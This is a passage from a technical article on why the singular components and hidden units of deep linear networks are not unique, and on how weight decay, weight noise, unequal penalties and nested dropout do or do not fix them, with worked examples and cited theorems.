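Both splits describe the same function, and each is unique given its units. A common unit is natural for the pixels of one image, but there is no obvious way to scale a person's height against their income, so the components depend on the relative scale used in the data.

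In *A Generalized Least Squares Matrix Decomposition*, Allen, Grosenick and Taylor (2011) make the measure of length an explicit choice. They weight the rows and columns of a data matrix, take the singular value decomposition of the weighted matrix, and convert the result back. Their components are perpendicular under the chosen weights. If both sets of weights have full rank and the strengths differ, the components are again unique up to sign.

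If the measure of length can be chosen freely, requiring the vectors in the terms to be perpendicular no longer restricts the terms, because any set of linearly independent vectors is perpendicular under some measure of length. Every way of writing a rank-r map as r rank-one terms, including the terms carried by the units of Network A, is therefore a singular value decomposition under some measure of length. The ordinary singular components are special because they use the ordinary measure of length.

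One response is to standardise the units. Uhlmann (2026), in *A Generalized Matrix Inverse that is Consistent with Respect to Diagonal Transformations*, constructs a version of the singular value decomposition that does not depend on the units. *Generalised Entanglement Entropies from Unit-Invariant Singular Value Decomposition* (2025) describes a procedure for matrices with no zero entries. It rescales the rows and columns until the absolute values of the entries in each have a geometric mean of one, then takes the singular values. Both [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and [[20, 1], [10, 2]] become [[1.41, 0.71], [0.71, 1.41]], with singular values 2.12 and 0.71. Unlike ordinary singular values, these change when one rotates the inputs.

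Uhlmann's main subject is the pseudoinverse, which also depends on units, so the least-squares map depends on them too when inputs are redundant. Suppose two inputs are always equal during training and the target is their sum. The smallest weights that fit are (1, 1). If the first input is recorded in units ten times larger, the smallest weights that fit, converted back to the original units, are about (0.02, 1.98). The two maps agree on the training data but give different outputs whenever the two inputs differ.

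### Three decompositions of the same task

Another response is to let the data set the scale, so that an input direction counts for more if the inputs vary more along it. This gives three matrices that one might decompose:

- the map W, which equals Σ_yx Σ_xx^-1 when Σ_xx is invertible;
- the map times the square root of the input covariance, W Σ_xx^(1/2);
- the input-output covariance Σ_yx, which equals W Σ_xx.

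Decomposing W shows how strongly the function amplifies inputs of a given length, whether or not such inputs are common. It is the right choice for finding the small disturbance that would change the output most.

The matrix W Σ_xx^(1/2) matters for prediction because replacing W with another map B raises the average squared error by the average of |(W − B)x|^2, which equals the squared Frobenius norm of (W − B) Σ_xx^(1/2). By Eckart and Young's theorem, keeping the k strongest components of W Σ_xx^(1/2) and multiplying the result on the right by Σ_xx^(-1/2) gives the best B of rank k. Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression. In *On Reduced Rank Regression*, Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026) prove that this solution agrees with Alan Izenman's 1975 formula, which projects the ordinary least-squares predictions onto the k output directions in which they vary most.

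When the narrowest hidden layer of a deep linear network has only k units, reduced-rank regression gives the best map. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) shows that, among maps of rank k, every point of zero gradient except this best map is a saddle point. *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression* (2025) writes the rank-k solution as a sum of k rank-one solutions in order of strength, so widening the bottleneck adds terms to the best map without changing the earlier ones. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (2025) proves that the same solution appears in linear autoencoders that learn to remove noise from their inputs.

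Decomposing Σ_yx gives the pairs of input and output directions that vary together most. This decomposition describes the start of training from small weights, when the map is close to zero and the gradient therefore depends on the data almost entirely through Σ_yx.

To see how far the three can disagree, let the first input have variance 4 and the second variance 1, with no correlation between them. For W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the results are:

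| Matrix decomposed | Strengths | Top output direction | Added error if only the top component remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3, 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.50 |
| W Σ_xx^(1/2) | 4.84, 1.24 | (0.84, 0.54) | 1.53 |
| Σ_yx | 9.13, 1.32 | (0.88, 0.47) | 1.68 |

The last column gives the error of the rank-one map that results from each choice, after undoing any multiplication by the covariance. Reduced-rank regression has the smallest error by definition. Truncating W itself gives an error over 60 percent larger, because the dropped component depends on the difference between the inputs, which varies more than it would if Σ_xx = I.

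For whitened inputs, all three matrices are the same. They also share their directions whenever the input directions of W are eigenvectors of Σ_xx, a case that Saxe and colleagues analyse. If a component has strength s in W and the inputs have variance λ along its direction, its strengths in the three decompositions are s, s√λ and sλ, so the order of the components can differ between decompositions. For example, a component with strength 1 and input variance 16 ranks below one with strength 3 and input variance 1 in W, but above it in the other two.

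The difference is largest for a network that learns to reproduce its input. If no layer is too narrow, the learned map W is the identity, whose components are arbitrary. W Σ_xx^(1/2) then equals Σ_xx^(1/2), and Σ_yx equals Σ_xx, so the components of both are the principal components of the data. These are unique if the variances along them differ.

Including the data also removes the dependence on input units. Changing the units of x changes W and Σ_xx in ways that cancel in the predictions, so each term of reduced-rank regression remains the same function of the input. The terms still depend on the output units and the input distribution. Braun and colleagues show that, in a two-layer network, penalising large weights favours the components of W, while penalising large hidden activity and output weights favours those of the fitted outputs, which correspond to W Σ_xx^(1/2).

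### Alternatives to orthogonality

Orthogonality makes the components unique, but the causes behind the data may not have perpendicular effects. Suppose that two independent, unobserved causes, z_1 and z_2, produce the measurements (2z_1 + z_2, z_1 + 2z_2). The effects of the causes point along (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are 37 degrees apart. The principal components of the measurements point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so neither component matches a cause.

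Allen and colleagues report that the first several principal components of functional MRI data often capture dependencies in the noise across space and time, and that later ones mix noise with brain activity. Ordinary squared error suits noise that is independent and equally large in every entry, which is a poor description of neighbouring points in a brain scan. In the tree data of Saxe and colleagues, by contrast, the components follow the true categories, except that components of equal strength can be chosen in more than one way. They follow the categories because contrasts between the branches of a regular tree are perpendicular.

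Independent component analysis replaces orthogonality with the assumption that the causes are statistically independent and at most one has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It needs this assumption because covariance alone cannot identify the causes. If z_1 and z_2 are Gaussian with equal variance, rotating them gives two new variables that are also independent and Gaussian, so the measurements cannot distinguish the original pair from the rotated one. If the causes are uniformly distributed instead, their joint values fill a square, and rotating the square makes the coordinates dependent. The method searches for independent coordinates and recovers (2, 1) and (1, 2) up to order, sign and scale.

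Without assumptions of this kind, even nonlinear models leave a linear mixture undetermined. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied a family of models that includes many classifiers and the language models BERT and GPT-2. If two such models assign the same probabilities and the set of possible labels is diverse enough, their final representations differ only by an invertible matrix. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that extra constraints can remove this freedom. In one setting, the hidden variables are non-negative and there are as many units as variables. Requiring the units' activity to be non-negative and keeping it small forces each unit to represent one variable. In their experiments, every combination of data and output layer recovered the variables up to a linear mixture, but only suitable data with a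 non-negative output layer aligned single units with single variables.

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain test scores by a few underlying abilities, has the same problem, known as rotation. It models each score as a weighted sum of uncorrelated factors plus noise, and calls the weights loadings. Suppose one factor has loadings (1, 1, 0, 0) on four tests and another has (0, 0, 1, 1). Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives loadings (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71), which predict the same correlations. Both pairs are consistent with a singular value decomposition of the loadings, because the two factors have the same strength.

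A common remedy is varimax, which Henry Kaiser proposed in 1958. It picks the rotation for which the squared loadings of each factor vary most, so that each factor has a few large loadings and many near zero. Here it recovers the original pair. In the four-item example of Saxe and colleagues, the same criterion would select the contrasts within single pairs. The result can be wrong if every ability really does affect every test, because varimax still favors factors that affect only a few.

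The causes themselves can also be sparse, with only a few active at once. Zhou and Klindt show that one can then recover more causes than there are measured dimensions. If at most k causes are active at a time, any two different patterns of activity must produce different measurements. This holds if the measurement matrix maps no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero.

Three-way data can identify the terms without orthogonality, independence or sparsity. Suppose the read and write vectors of two units stay the same across two conditions, but the units' contributions change in different proportions. In the first condition, the map is W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. In the second, the contribution of Network A's first unit doubles, which gives W' = [[4, 1], [2, 2]]. The read vectors cancel in the product W'W⁻¹, which has eigenvectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) with eigenvalues 2 and 1. These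 eigenvectors are Network A's write vectors.

Joseph Kruskal proved a general condition for this in 1977. An array with three indices is a sum of R terms, each the product of three vectors, and one collects the vectors of each kind in a matrix. Let k_A be the largest number such that any k_A columns of the first matrix are linearly independent, and define k_B and k_C in the same way for the others. If

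k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

the terms are unique up to their order. In the example, all three numbers are 2 and R = 2, so the condition just holds. It fails if both contributions double together, because the second map is then a multiple of the first and adds no information. A trained deep linear network supplies only one map, so using Kruskal's theorem would require a series of maps that share their read and write vectors while the contributions of the units vary.

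## Do small weights or robustness to noise fix the hidden units?

Penalizing large weights removes much of the freedom in the hidden layers of a deep linear network, and so does requiring the network to tolerate small random errors in its weights. Neither fixes the individual units, because both allow any rotation or reflection of each hidden layer. A unit can therefore still mix the singular components in any proportions.

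### The smallest weights that compute a given map

Weight decay, a common training practice, adds a multiple of the total squared weight to the loss. In the small network that computes abx, suppose the task requires ab = s for some positive s. Because a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab, the total squared weight is at least 2s, and it equals 2s only when a = b. Of all the solutions on the curve ab = s, only a = b = √s and a = b = −√s have the smallest total squared weight.

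Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, give the same identity for matrices. For any A and B whose product AB is square, with B^T the same shape as A,

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² = ‖A − B^T‖² + 2 tr(AB).

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Multiplying out the first term on the right proves it.

Now take any two-layer network with W_2 W_1 = W. Write W = U S V^T, keeping only the r components with positive strength, and apply the identity to A = U^T W_2 and B = W_1 V. Their product is U^T W V = S, whose trace is the sum of the strengths, so

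‖U^T W_2‖² + ‖W_1 V‖² = ‖U^T W_2 − (W_1 V)^T‖² + 2(s_1 + ... + s_r).

Multiplying W_2 by U^T discards whatever W_2 writes outside the output directions of W, so it cannot increase the norm. Likewise, ‖W_1 V‖ is at most ‖W_1‖. It follows that

‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖² ≥ 2(s_1 + ... + s_r).

For equality, W_1 must read only along the input directions of W, W_2 must write only along its output directions, and U^T W_2 must be the transpose of M = W_1 V. Then M^T M = U^T W_2 W_1 V = S, which means that M = R S^(1/2) for some matrix R whose columns are perpendicular and of length one. The minimum-weight-norm solutions are therefore exactly

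W_1 = R S^(1/2) V^T and W_2 = U S^(1/2) R^T.

Any such R gives the same total. If the hidden layer has r units, R is an orthogonal matrix; without the penalty, it could be any invertible matrix. For an invertible map in a network of constant width 100, the penalty reduces the freedom in the hidden layer from 10,000 dimensions to 4,950.

The map in the worked example has strengths 3 and 1, so the smallest possible total is 8. Factorisations B (R = I) and C (R = V) both reach it.

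### What a single unit can still do

Let ρ be a unit's row of R. The unit's read and write vectors are then

√s_1 ρ_1 v_1 + √s_2 ρ_2 v_2 + ... and √s_1 ρ_1 u_1 + √s_2 ρ_2 u_2 + ...

The number ρ_k² is the unit's share of component k, and each component's shares add up to 1 across all the units. In a hidden layer of r units, ρ can be any vector of length one. A unit can carry a single component, as in factorisation B, or half of each of two components, as in C.

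Under the penalty, a unit's read vector determines its write vector, because replacing each v in the first with the matching u gives the second. The read vector's direction also determines its length, but it can still point in any direction within the span of the input directions. In the worked example, unit 1 can read only the first input, with read and write vectors both equal to (1.225, 0). Unit 2's read and write vectors are then both (0.707, 1.414). The two contributions add up to W, and the total squared weight is 8, the minimum, so even a network with the smallest possible weights can contain a detector for the first input.

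The effect of ablating a unit also remains ambiguous. For whitened inputs, deleting a unit adds an error of (s_1 ρ_1² + s_2 ρ_2² + ...)². In the worked example, this error can take any value from 1 to 9, depending on the rotation. Without the penalty, it had no upper limit.

When the hidden layer has more units than the rank of the map, a unit can also carry less than a full share, or nothing. For example, a map of rank one has a single component, which 100 hidden units can divide in any way that makes their shares add up to 1.

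### Deeper networks

With L weight matrices, the smallest total is L times the sum of s^(2/L) over the components. To see why, insert I + εa, for a small number ε and any square matrix a, after layer l, and undo it in layer l + 1. The map stays the same, and the total squared weight changes by

2ε tr[a(W_l W_l^T − W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1})],

plus much smaller terms. At a minimum this must be zero for every a, so W_l W_l^T = W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1}. Weights that satisfy this condition at every hidden layer are called balanced.

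Repeatedly substituting the balance condition into W W^T gives (W_L W_L^T)^L. The strengths of the last matrix are therefore the L-th roots of the strengths of W, and balance gives every other matrix the same strengths. The squared norm of each matrix is the sum of s^(2/L) over the strengths s of W. All balanced weights for W therefore have the same total squared norm, so all of them are minima.

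Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, prove that for square matrices and a map of full rank, the minima are exactly the balanced weights. They use the Kempf–Ness theorem, which concerns the shortest vectors that a group of symmetries can reach. The theorem also shows that any two minima differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layers. They then study the flow that reduces the sum of squared weights as fast as possible while keeping the map fixed. Under this flow, the imbalance W_l W_l^T − W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1} shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t) at every hidden layer, whatever the map.

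Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, call the smallest penalty that can produce a function its representation cost. For a deep linear network they average the squared norms over the layers, which gives the sum of s^(2/L). Three maps whose strengths add up to 4 show the effect of depth:

| Strengths of the map | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 10 | Limit as L grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
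| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.30 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 2.73 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 1 |

With two matrices, the penalty depends only on the sum of the strengths, the nuclear norm. With more matrices, it favours unequal strengths, and as the number of matrices grows without bound, it depends only on the rank. Depth changes which maps the penalty favours, but the hidden units remain just as arbitrary because each hidden layer can still be rotated independently.

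The penalty can also create bad local minima in deeper networks. According to *Implicit bias of SGD in L_2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023), the penalised loss of a two-layer network has only global minima and saddle points, while deeper networks can have local minima of different ranks. For example, in a network that computes abcx, small weights change the squared error only through the product abc, which is much smaller than the penalty on a² + b² + c², so any small move away from all-zero weights raises the loss. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, prove that zero is always a local minimum for networks with one output and at least two hidden layers.

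### Principal components in a linear autoencoder

Weight decay also changes the map itself. With whitened inputs and a two-layer network, adding λ times the total squared weight to the average squared error lowers every component's strength by λ, or to zero if the strength is less than λ. In the worked example, λ = 0.5 gives strengths of 2.5 and 0.5, and λ = 1 leaves only the first component, with strength 2.

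This shrinkage matters most in a linear autoencoder, a two-layer network that learns to reproduce its input through a narrow hidden layer of k units. The first matrix is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Without a penalty, the best map projects the data onto the subspace spanned by the k leading principal components. All its positive strengths equal 1, so the map determines this subspace but not the principal directions within it.

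Kunin and colleagues began their work after reading a 2018 paper by Plaut that seemed to contradict this. The paper presented a theorem, along with experiments, stating that the singular vectors of a trained decoder are the principal directions. Kunin and colleagues found that the code used weight decay, a penalty the theorem left out. The experiments were sound but depended on that penalty, and Plaut retracted the theorem after corresponding with them.

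With the penalty, Kunin and colleagues prove that W_1 = W_2^T wherever the gradient is zero, including at saddle points. They call this the Transpose Theorem. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and let C = (I − W_2 W_1) X X^T. At a point of zero gradient, C is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Subtracting the transposed gradient for the decoder from the gradient for the encoder gives

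(W_1 − W_2^T)(C + λI) = 0.

Because λ is positive, C + λI is invertible, so the first factor must be zero.

They then find every point where the gradient is zero, assuming that the data vary by different amounts along the principal directions. Let σ_i² be the sum of the squared coordinates of the training inputs along direction i. At the global minimum, the map multiplies each of the top k directions by 1 − λ/σ_i² if σ_i² is greater than λ, and by zero otherwise. With λ = 5, for example, the map multiplies directions with σ² = 100, 25 and 4 by 0.95, 0.8 and 0, so the network discards the third direction even if a third hidden unit is available.

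The penalty gives the surviving directions different strengths, which makes the components of the map unique. It also balances the weights, so one can read those components from the decoder alone. A penalty on ‖W_2 W_1‖² also makes the components unique, but it doesn't balance the weights because it still permits every invertible change of hidden basis. Kunin and colleagues trained autoencoders with nine hidden units on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared no penalty, a penalty on the product and a penalty on the separate matrices. The decoder's singular vectors matched the principal directions, up to sign, only when the separate matrices were penalized.

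Even then, one has to compute the decoder's singular value decomposition to find the principal directions, because the decoder's individual columns, the write vectors of the hidden units, are rotated mixtures of those directions. Baldi and Hornik's "random" matrix C remains, but it is now a rotation or reflection.

### Small weights or small activity

For general tasks, Braun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of minimum-norm solution among the weights with the lowest training error. The first kind minimises ‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖² and has the form proved above, with U S V^T now standing for the least-squares map. Saxe and colleagues had derived this form for whitened inputs and a full-rank task with as many inputs as outputs, and Braun and colleagues remove those restrictions.

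The second kind minimises ‖W_1 X‖² + ‖W_2‖², which is the total squared hidden activity on the training inputs plus the total squared readout weights. The same proof works with W_1 X in place of W_1 and the fitted outputs WX in place of W. If the decomposition of the fitted outputs is M N O^T, then

W_1 X = R N^(1/2) O^T and W_2 = M N^(1/2) R^T.

This penalty does not constrain how W_1 acts on input directions that do not occur in training, whereas minimising the weights makes W_1 map them to zero.

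Both kinds leave a matrix R free, but R cancels in the inner products between hidden activity patterns. Each kind therefore has a unique representational similarity matrix, which is X^T V S V^T X for small weights and O N O^T for small activity. Braun and colleagues call hidden activity task-specific when the training data determine this matrix.

The two matrices coincide for whitened inputs but can otherwise differ considerably. In the worked example, suppose the training inputs are (10, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine between their hidden patterns is 0.5 if the weights are as small as possible, and 0.29 if instead the activity and readout weights are as small as possible.

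The second matrix is the square root of the similarity matrix of the fitted outputs, so it does not depend on how the inputs are coded if the fitted outputs stay the same. In the earlier task with 16 items, minimising activity and readout weights gives a similarity matrix that follows the tree of categories, while minimising the weights gives one that combines the tree with chance similarities between the random input vectors. In both cases the activity of individual units looks unstructured. A neuroscientist could recover the tree from such a network by comparing similarity matrices, but might well miss it when recording from single units.

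### Which kinds of noise matter

Task-specific activity may have a practical advantage that explains why brains and trained networks often seem to use it. Braun and colleagues test several possible advantages in two-layer linear networks by comparing solutions that all have the lowest training error.

Test error depends only on the learned map, so better performance on new data does not favor any particular hidden units. The lowest test error comes from the least-squares map plus a correction for input directions that were absent from training, and the two layers can factor this map in any way.

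Robustness to noisy inputs fails to fix the hidden units for the same reason. Independent noise of variance σ² in each input adds σ²‖W‖² to the average squared error. This penalty favours the least-squares map, which has the smallest norm, but nearly any hidden activity is compatible with that map, as we saw with the elephant network.

Noise in the weights is different. If Ξ_1 and Ξ_2 are random errors in the two matrices, the output for an input x changes by

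W_2 Ξ_1 x + Ξ_2 W_1 x + Ξ_2 Ξ_1 x.

The readout weights amplify errors in the first layer, and the hidden activity amplifies errors in the second. When the errors are independent with mean zero, the cross-terms average to zero, and the expected size of the term containing the product of the two errors does not depend on the weights. The expected extra error is therefore a weighted sum of ‖W_2‖² and ‖W_1 X‖², plus a constant. The most robust networks have small hidden activity and small readout weights, so their hidden activity is task-specific.

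In the worked example, with whitened inputs and noise of variance σ² in every weight, the extra error is 24σ² for factorisation A and 16σ² for B and C, apart from a constant that is the same for all three. Robustness to weight noise therefore favours B and C over A but does not distinguish between B and C, although only B gives each component its own unit. The network whose first unit depends only on the first input also has an extra error of 16σ². Input noise adds the same error to all four networks.

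Weight noise of equal variance leaves the rotation free because its average effect is the same along every set of hidden axes. The average effect does depend on the axes when the noise multiplies each unit's activity by its own random factor. Ziyin and colleagues study this kind of noise together with weight decay in networks with one output, and find that all the units in a hidden layer make the same contribution to the output at the global minimum. Suppose the network must compute 2x, with x of variance 1, and the random factors are independent with mean 1 and variance σ². If one unit produces the whole output, the noise adds 4σ² to the mean squared error. If four units contribute 0.5x each, the noise adds only σ² because their errors partly cancel.

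This noise fixes every unit up to sign by making the units copies of one another. A single-output map has only one component, so the result does not show how such noise would divide several components among the units.

Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to weight noise, or training methods that favour small weights, could explain why different brains and networks have similar representations. They present this as a bias that some systems may have, not as a general principle. Their theorems compare finished solutions and do not show that learning reaches the robust ones.

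### A test in a nonlinear network

Braun and colleagues also tested their conclusions on networks with the ReLU activation function. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units to classify MNIST digits, starting from small random weights, and repeated this for eight random starts. Since no one has a full description of the solutions of such networks, they altered the trained weights in four ways that leave the function unchanged, at least on the training images:

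- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor;
- adding units with random incoming weights and no outgoing weights;
- duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies;
- changing the first-layer weights along input directions that do not occur in the training images.

Noise in the inputs harmed only the networks with the last alteration, because it activated directions that had been inactive during training. Noise in the weights affected those networks no more than the original ones, but it raised the test error of the other three kinds faster. Of those three, duplication raised the error least, because noise in the copies partly averages out. With almost no noise, none of the alterations raised the test error.

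These results agree with the linear theory but cover a narrower question. The altered networks are deliberately wasteful versions of the trained ones, so the test shows that the trained networks are more robust than these alternatives, not that they are the most robust possible.

In a separate demonstration, Braun and colleagues changed a trained network so that its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image, but the exact outputs were allowed to change.

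### How much freedom remains for a given map

In *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, Menon and Yu (2025) measure the set of balanced weights that compute a given map. They assume that all the layers have the same width n and that the map has full rank and distinct strengths. The balanced weights then have the form

W_l = Q_l S^(1/L) Q_{l−1}^T,

where Q_0 = V and Q_L = U. The matrices Q_1 to Q_{L−1}, one for each hidden layer, can be any orthogonal matrices. The set has (L − 1)n(n − 1)/2 dimensions. For the earlier network of three 100-by-100 matrices, that is 9,900 dimensions, compared with 20,000 when the weights can have any size.

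The number of dimensions is the same for every such map, but the volume of the set is not. Menon and Yu call the logarithm of this volume the entropy of the map, by analogy with physics, where entropy counts the microscopic states that look the same from outside. Their formula is

entropy = (L − 1) log c_n + ½ Σ log[(s_i² − s_j²) / (s_i^(2/L) − s_j^(2/L))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of components and c_n is the volume of the set of n-by-n orthogonal matrices. For two layers, the fraction simplifies to s_i + s_j.

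In the worked example, the set consists of two circles, one for rotations and one for reflections. Every point on them has a total squared weight of 8, so each circle has radius √8 and length about 17.8. Doubling the map would increase the radius to 4 and the length to about 25.1.

Entropy could help select a map when several fit the data equally well, as when a network fills in the missing entries of a matrix. Menon and Yu add random movement within the set of balanced weights, which favours maps with higher entropy. They conjecture that in such tasks gradient descent finds the solutions this process selects as the noise becomes very small.

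However, entropy cannot select a hidden basis for a given map, because rotating a hidden layer preserves distances within the set. The region around the singular components is therefore no larger than the corresponding region around any other basis. If one draws the weights of a width-100 network uniformly from this set, a typical unit's largest share of any component is only about 7 percent.

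## Can each hidden unit be made to carry one component?

Making the weights as small as possible determines the hidden layer of a two-layer network only up to an orthogonal matrix R. Each row of R gives one unit's mixture of the components. With one unit per component, each unit carries a single component only if R has exactly one nonzero entry, 1 or −1, in every row and column. Such a matrix reorders the units and may flip their signs. Any other orthogonal matrix mixes components within at least one unit, so the training objective must assign those matrices a higher loss.

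### A different penalty for each unit

Ordinary weight decay penalises every unit at the same rate, so rotating the hidden units does not change the penalty. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, gave each unit its own rate. The penalty multiplies the squared incoming and outgoing weights of unit i by p_i, with p_1 < p_2 < ... < p_k. The penalty is then lowest when the strongest component, which needs the largest weights, is in the unit with the lowest rate.

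In the worked example, unit 1 of factorisation B has a total squared weight of 6 and unit 2 has 2, so the penalty is 6p_1 + 2p_2. Each unit of factorisation C has a total of 4, so the penalty is 4p_1 + 4p_2. C's penalty minus B's is 2(p_2 − p_1), so B has the smaller penalty whenever p_1 is smaller than p_2. In that case, swapping the units of B gives a penalty of 2p_1 + 6p_2, which is larger than both.

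No other factorisation of the map is as cheap as B. Let a_1 and a_2 be the length of each unit's read vector times the length of its write vector. Unit i costs at least 2p_i a_i, so the total is at least

2p_1(a_1 + a_2) + 2(p_2 − p_1)a_2.

The sum a_1 + a_2 is at least 4, the sum of the strengths. Unit 2 must supply whatever unit 1 leaves out, so a_2 is at least 1 by Eckart and Young's theorem. The penalty is therefore at least 8p_1 + 2(p_2 − p_1) = 6p_1 + 2p_2. It reaches this value only if unit 1 carries the stronger component and unit 2 the weaker one. The same argument works for any number of components with distinct strengths.

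Bao and colleagues proved their result for linear autoencoders, where the penalty also changes the map. Let σ_i² be the variance of the data along principal direction i, and suppose the k largest variances are distinct and the highest rate p_k is below σ_k². At every global minimum, the input and output weights of unit i both lie along principal direction i, and the map multiplies that direction by 1 − p_i/σ_i². Only the sign of each unit remains free. Every local minimum is a global minimum, so solutions with the units in the wrong order are not local minima, although their gradient is also zero.

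The condition on p_k is awkward, because someone who does not yet know the principal components does not know σ_k² either. One reviewer raised this point in the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper. Another called the regularisation schemes "somewhat artificial" and doubted that they correspond to any commonly used algorithm. Both objections seem fair. The theorem shows that a small change to weight decay is enough to identify the units, but it gives no reason to expect identified units in networks trained for other purposes.

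### Making the first units work alone

An older method changes the error instead of the penalty. Dropout deletes hidden units at random at each training step, usually independently of one another. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) instead drew a random number b and deleted every unit after the b-th, so unit 1 is always present and unit 5 is present only when units 1 to 4 are. Rippel and colleagues wanted codes that a user could shorten to any length with as little loss as possible, for compressing images and searching large image collections.

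On average, nested dropout minimises

q_1 E_1 + q_2 E_2 + ... + q_k E_k,

where E_b is the error using only the first b units and q_b is the probability of drawing b. The singular components, taken in order, minimise every one of these errors at once for whitened inputs. If every q_b is positive, any other optimal network must do the same. Its first b units must therefore give the best map of rank b for every b, so when the strengths are distinct, unit b carries component b.

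Suppose training deletes unit 2 of the worked example half the time. Unit 1 alone leaves an error of 1 in factorisation B, 4 in C and 9 in B with its units swapped. The error is zero when both units are present, so the average errors are half of these, and B in its original order again has the lowest.

Rippel and colleagues proved that the solution for an autoencoder is unique when the decoder's columns are also perpendicular and of length one. Even without this constraint, the only freedom left in the analysis by Bao and colleagues is to multiply a unit's read vector by a number and divide its write vector by the same number. *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (2026) likewise reports that, in the linear case, an ordered form of the reconstruction loss recovers the components in order without an orthogonality constraint. Ordinary reconstruction with an orthogonality penalty also recovers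 them, but not necessarily in order.

One can also drop the randomness and add up the errors directly. *σ-PCA* (2023) traces this approach to hierarchical PCA, a method from 2002. In *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020) gave all the errors equal weight and proved that every local minimum of the sum is global. The sum contains one error for each hidden unit, but they rewrote it so that it needs about as much computation as the ordinary squared error. On MNIST, with 100 hidden units, reconstructions that used only the first ten were much clearer after training with the new loss than after ordinary training. This is expected, since ordinary training gives no reason to put the most useful units first.

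Their theory also covers targets that differ from the inputs. Both methods still identify the units there, but they can give them different components. The nested errors measure prediction, so minimizing them selects the components of reduced-rank regression, which are those of W Σ_xx^(1/2). Small unequal weight penalties select the components of W itself. In the earlier example with input variances of 4 and 1, the first unit would write along (0.84, 0.54) under nested errors and along (0.71, 0.71) under unequal penalties.

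In a deeper network, nesting fixes the basis only in the layer where it deletes units. The basis of every other hidden layer remains free unless training deletes units there too.

### Why alignment is slow

Bao and colleagues found that training reaches the right map quickly and the right units very slowly. The worked example shows why. Starting from B, rotate the hidden layer by an angle t. The penalty becomes

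4(p_1 + p_2) − 2(p_2 − p_1) cos 2t,

and the map does not change at all. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the best and worst rotations differ by 0.04, whereas a network that outputs zero has an error of 10. The loss therefore resembles a narrow circular valley with steep sides and a nearly level floor. Gradient descent soon drops into the valley, then creeps around it. Someone watching the training error would conclude that training had finished long before the units were aligned.

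The condition number measures this problem as the ratio of the greatest curvature of the loss to the smallest at the minimum. Gradient descent has to keep its steps small enough for the steepest direction, so the time it needs in the flattest direction grows roughly in proportion to the ratio. For unequal penalties, Bao and colleagues proved that the condition number is at least

2(k − 1)(σ_1² − σ_k²) [(σ_2² − σ_k²) + ... + (σ_{k−1}² − σ_k²)] / (σ_1² σ_k²).

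For the deterministic form of nested dropout, it is at least 8σ_1²(k − 1)² / (σ_1² − σ_k²). Suppose the variances along the k leading directions are k, k − 1, ..., 1. The bounds are then:

| Hidden units | Unequal penalties | Nested dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 583 | 720 |
| 20 | 6,173 | 3,040 |

Larger penalties would make the valley floor steeper, but they can't grow much because all k rates must lie between zero and σ_k². Adding units therefore pushes the rates closer together. The bounds also assume the best possible choice of rates or probabilities, made with full knowledge of the variances, so real training is likely to be slower.

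Another difficulty with randomly drawn nested dropout is that late units rarely take part in training. Rippel and colleagues drew b from a geometric distribution, which makes each value slightly less likely than the one before. With 100 units and a ratio of 0.9, the last unit is present in about three of every 100,000 draws. To address this, they froze each unit once it had converged and concentrated on those after it.

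Bao and colleagues' experiments matched their analysis. They trained autoencoders with 20 hidden units on MNIST and tracked the distances to the correct subspace and to the correct individual directions. With equal penalties, the units never aligned with the individual directions. With unequal penalties or nested dropout, they aligned slowly under gradient descent with momentum and faster under the optimiser Adam. In a second test, on artificial data with 1,000 input dimensions, both regularised methods failed to reach even moderate alignment within 50,000 passes through the data when the hidden layer was large, even with Adam.

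Their own remedy, the rotation-augmented gradient, adds a small rotation of the hidden layer to every gradient step. If the activities of units 1 and 2 have covariance c, the rotation adds εc times unit 2's read vector to unit 1's, and subtracts εc times unit 1's read vector from unit 2's, where ε is a small positive number. This moves variance from unit 2 to unit 1 until their activities are uncorrelated. The method rotates the decoder to match, so in the limit of small steps the map changes exactly as it would without the rotation.

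On MNIST this rule aligned the units faster than either regularised loss did under gradient descent with momentum, and it worked much better with large hidden layers. Its speed still depends on the data, because near the solution the remaining correlations shrink at a rate set by the smallest gap between the variances. Oftadeh and colleagues saw the same limit with their loss. Training recovered most directions quickly but needed many more iterations for the last few, whose variances were very close.

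These methods are not needed to compute principal components, because a singular value decomposition of the decoder recovers them after training with equal penalties. The slow convergence matters more for interpreting theorems about global minima. Even if each unit carries a single component at every global minimum of a loss, the units can remain mixed in any network trained for a realistic time.

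### Ordinary dropout makes the units equal

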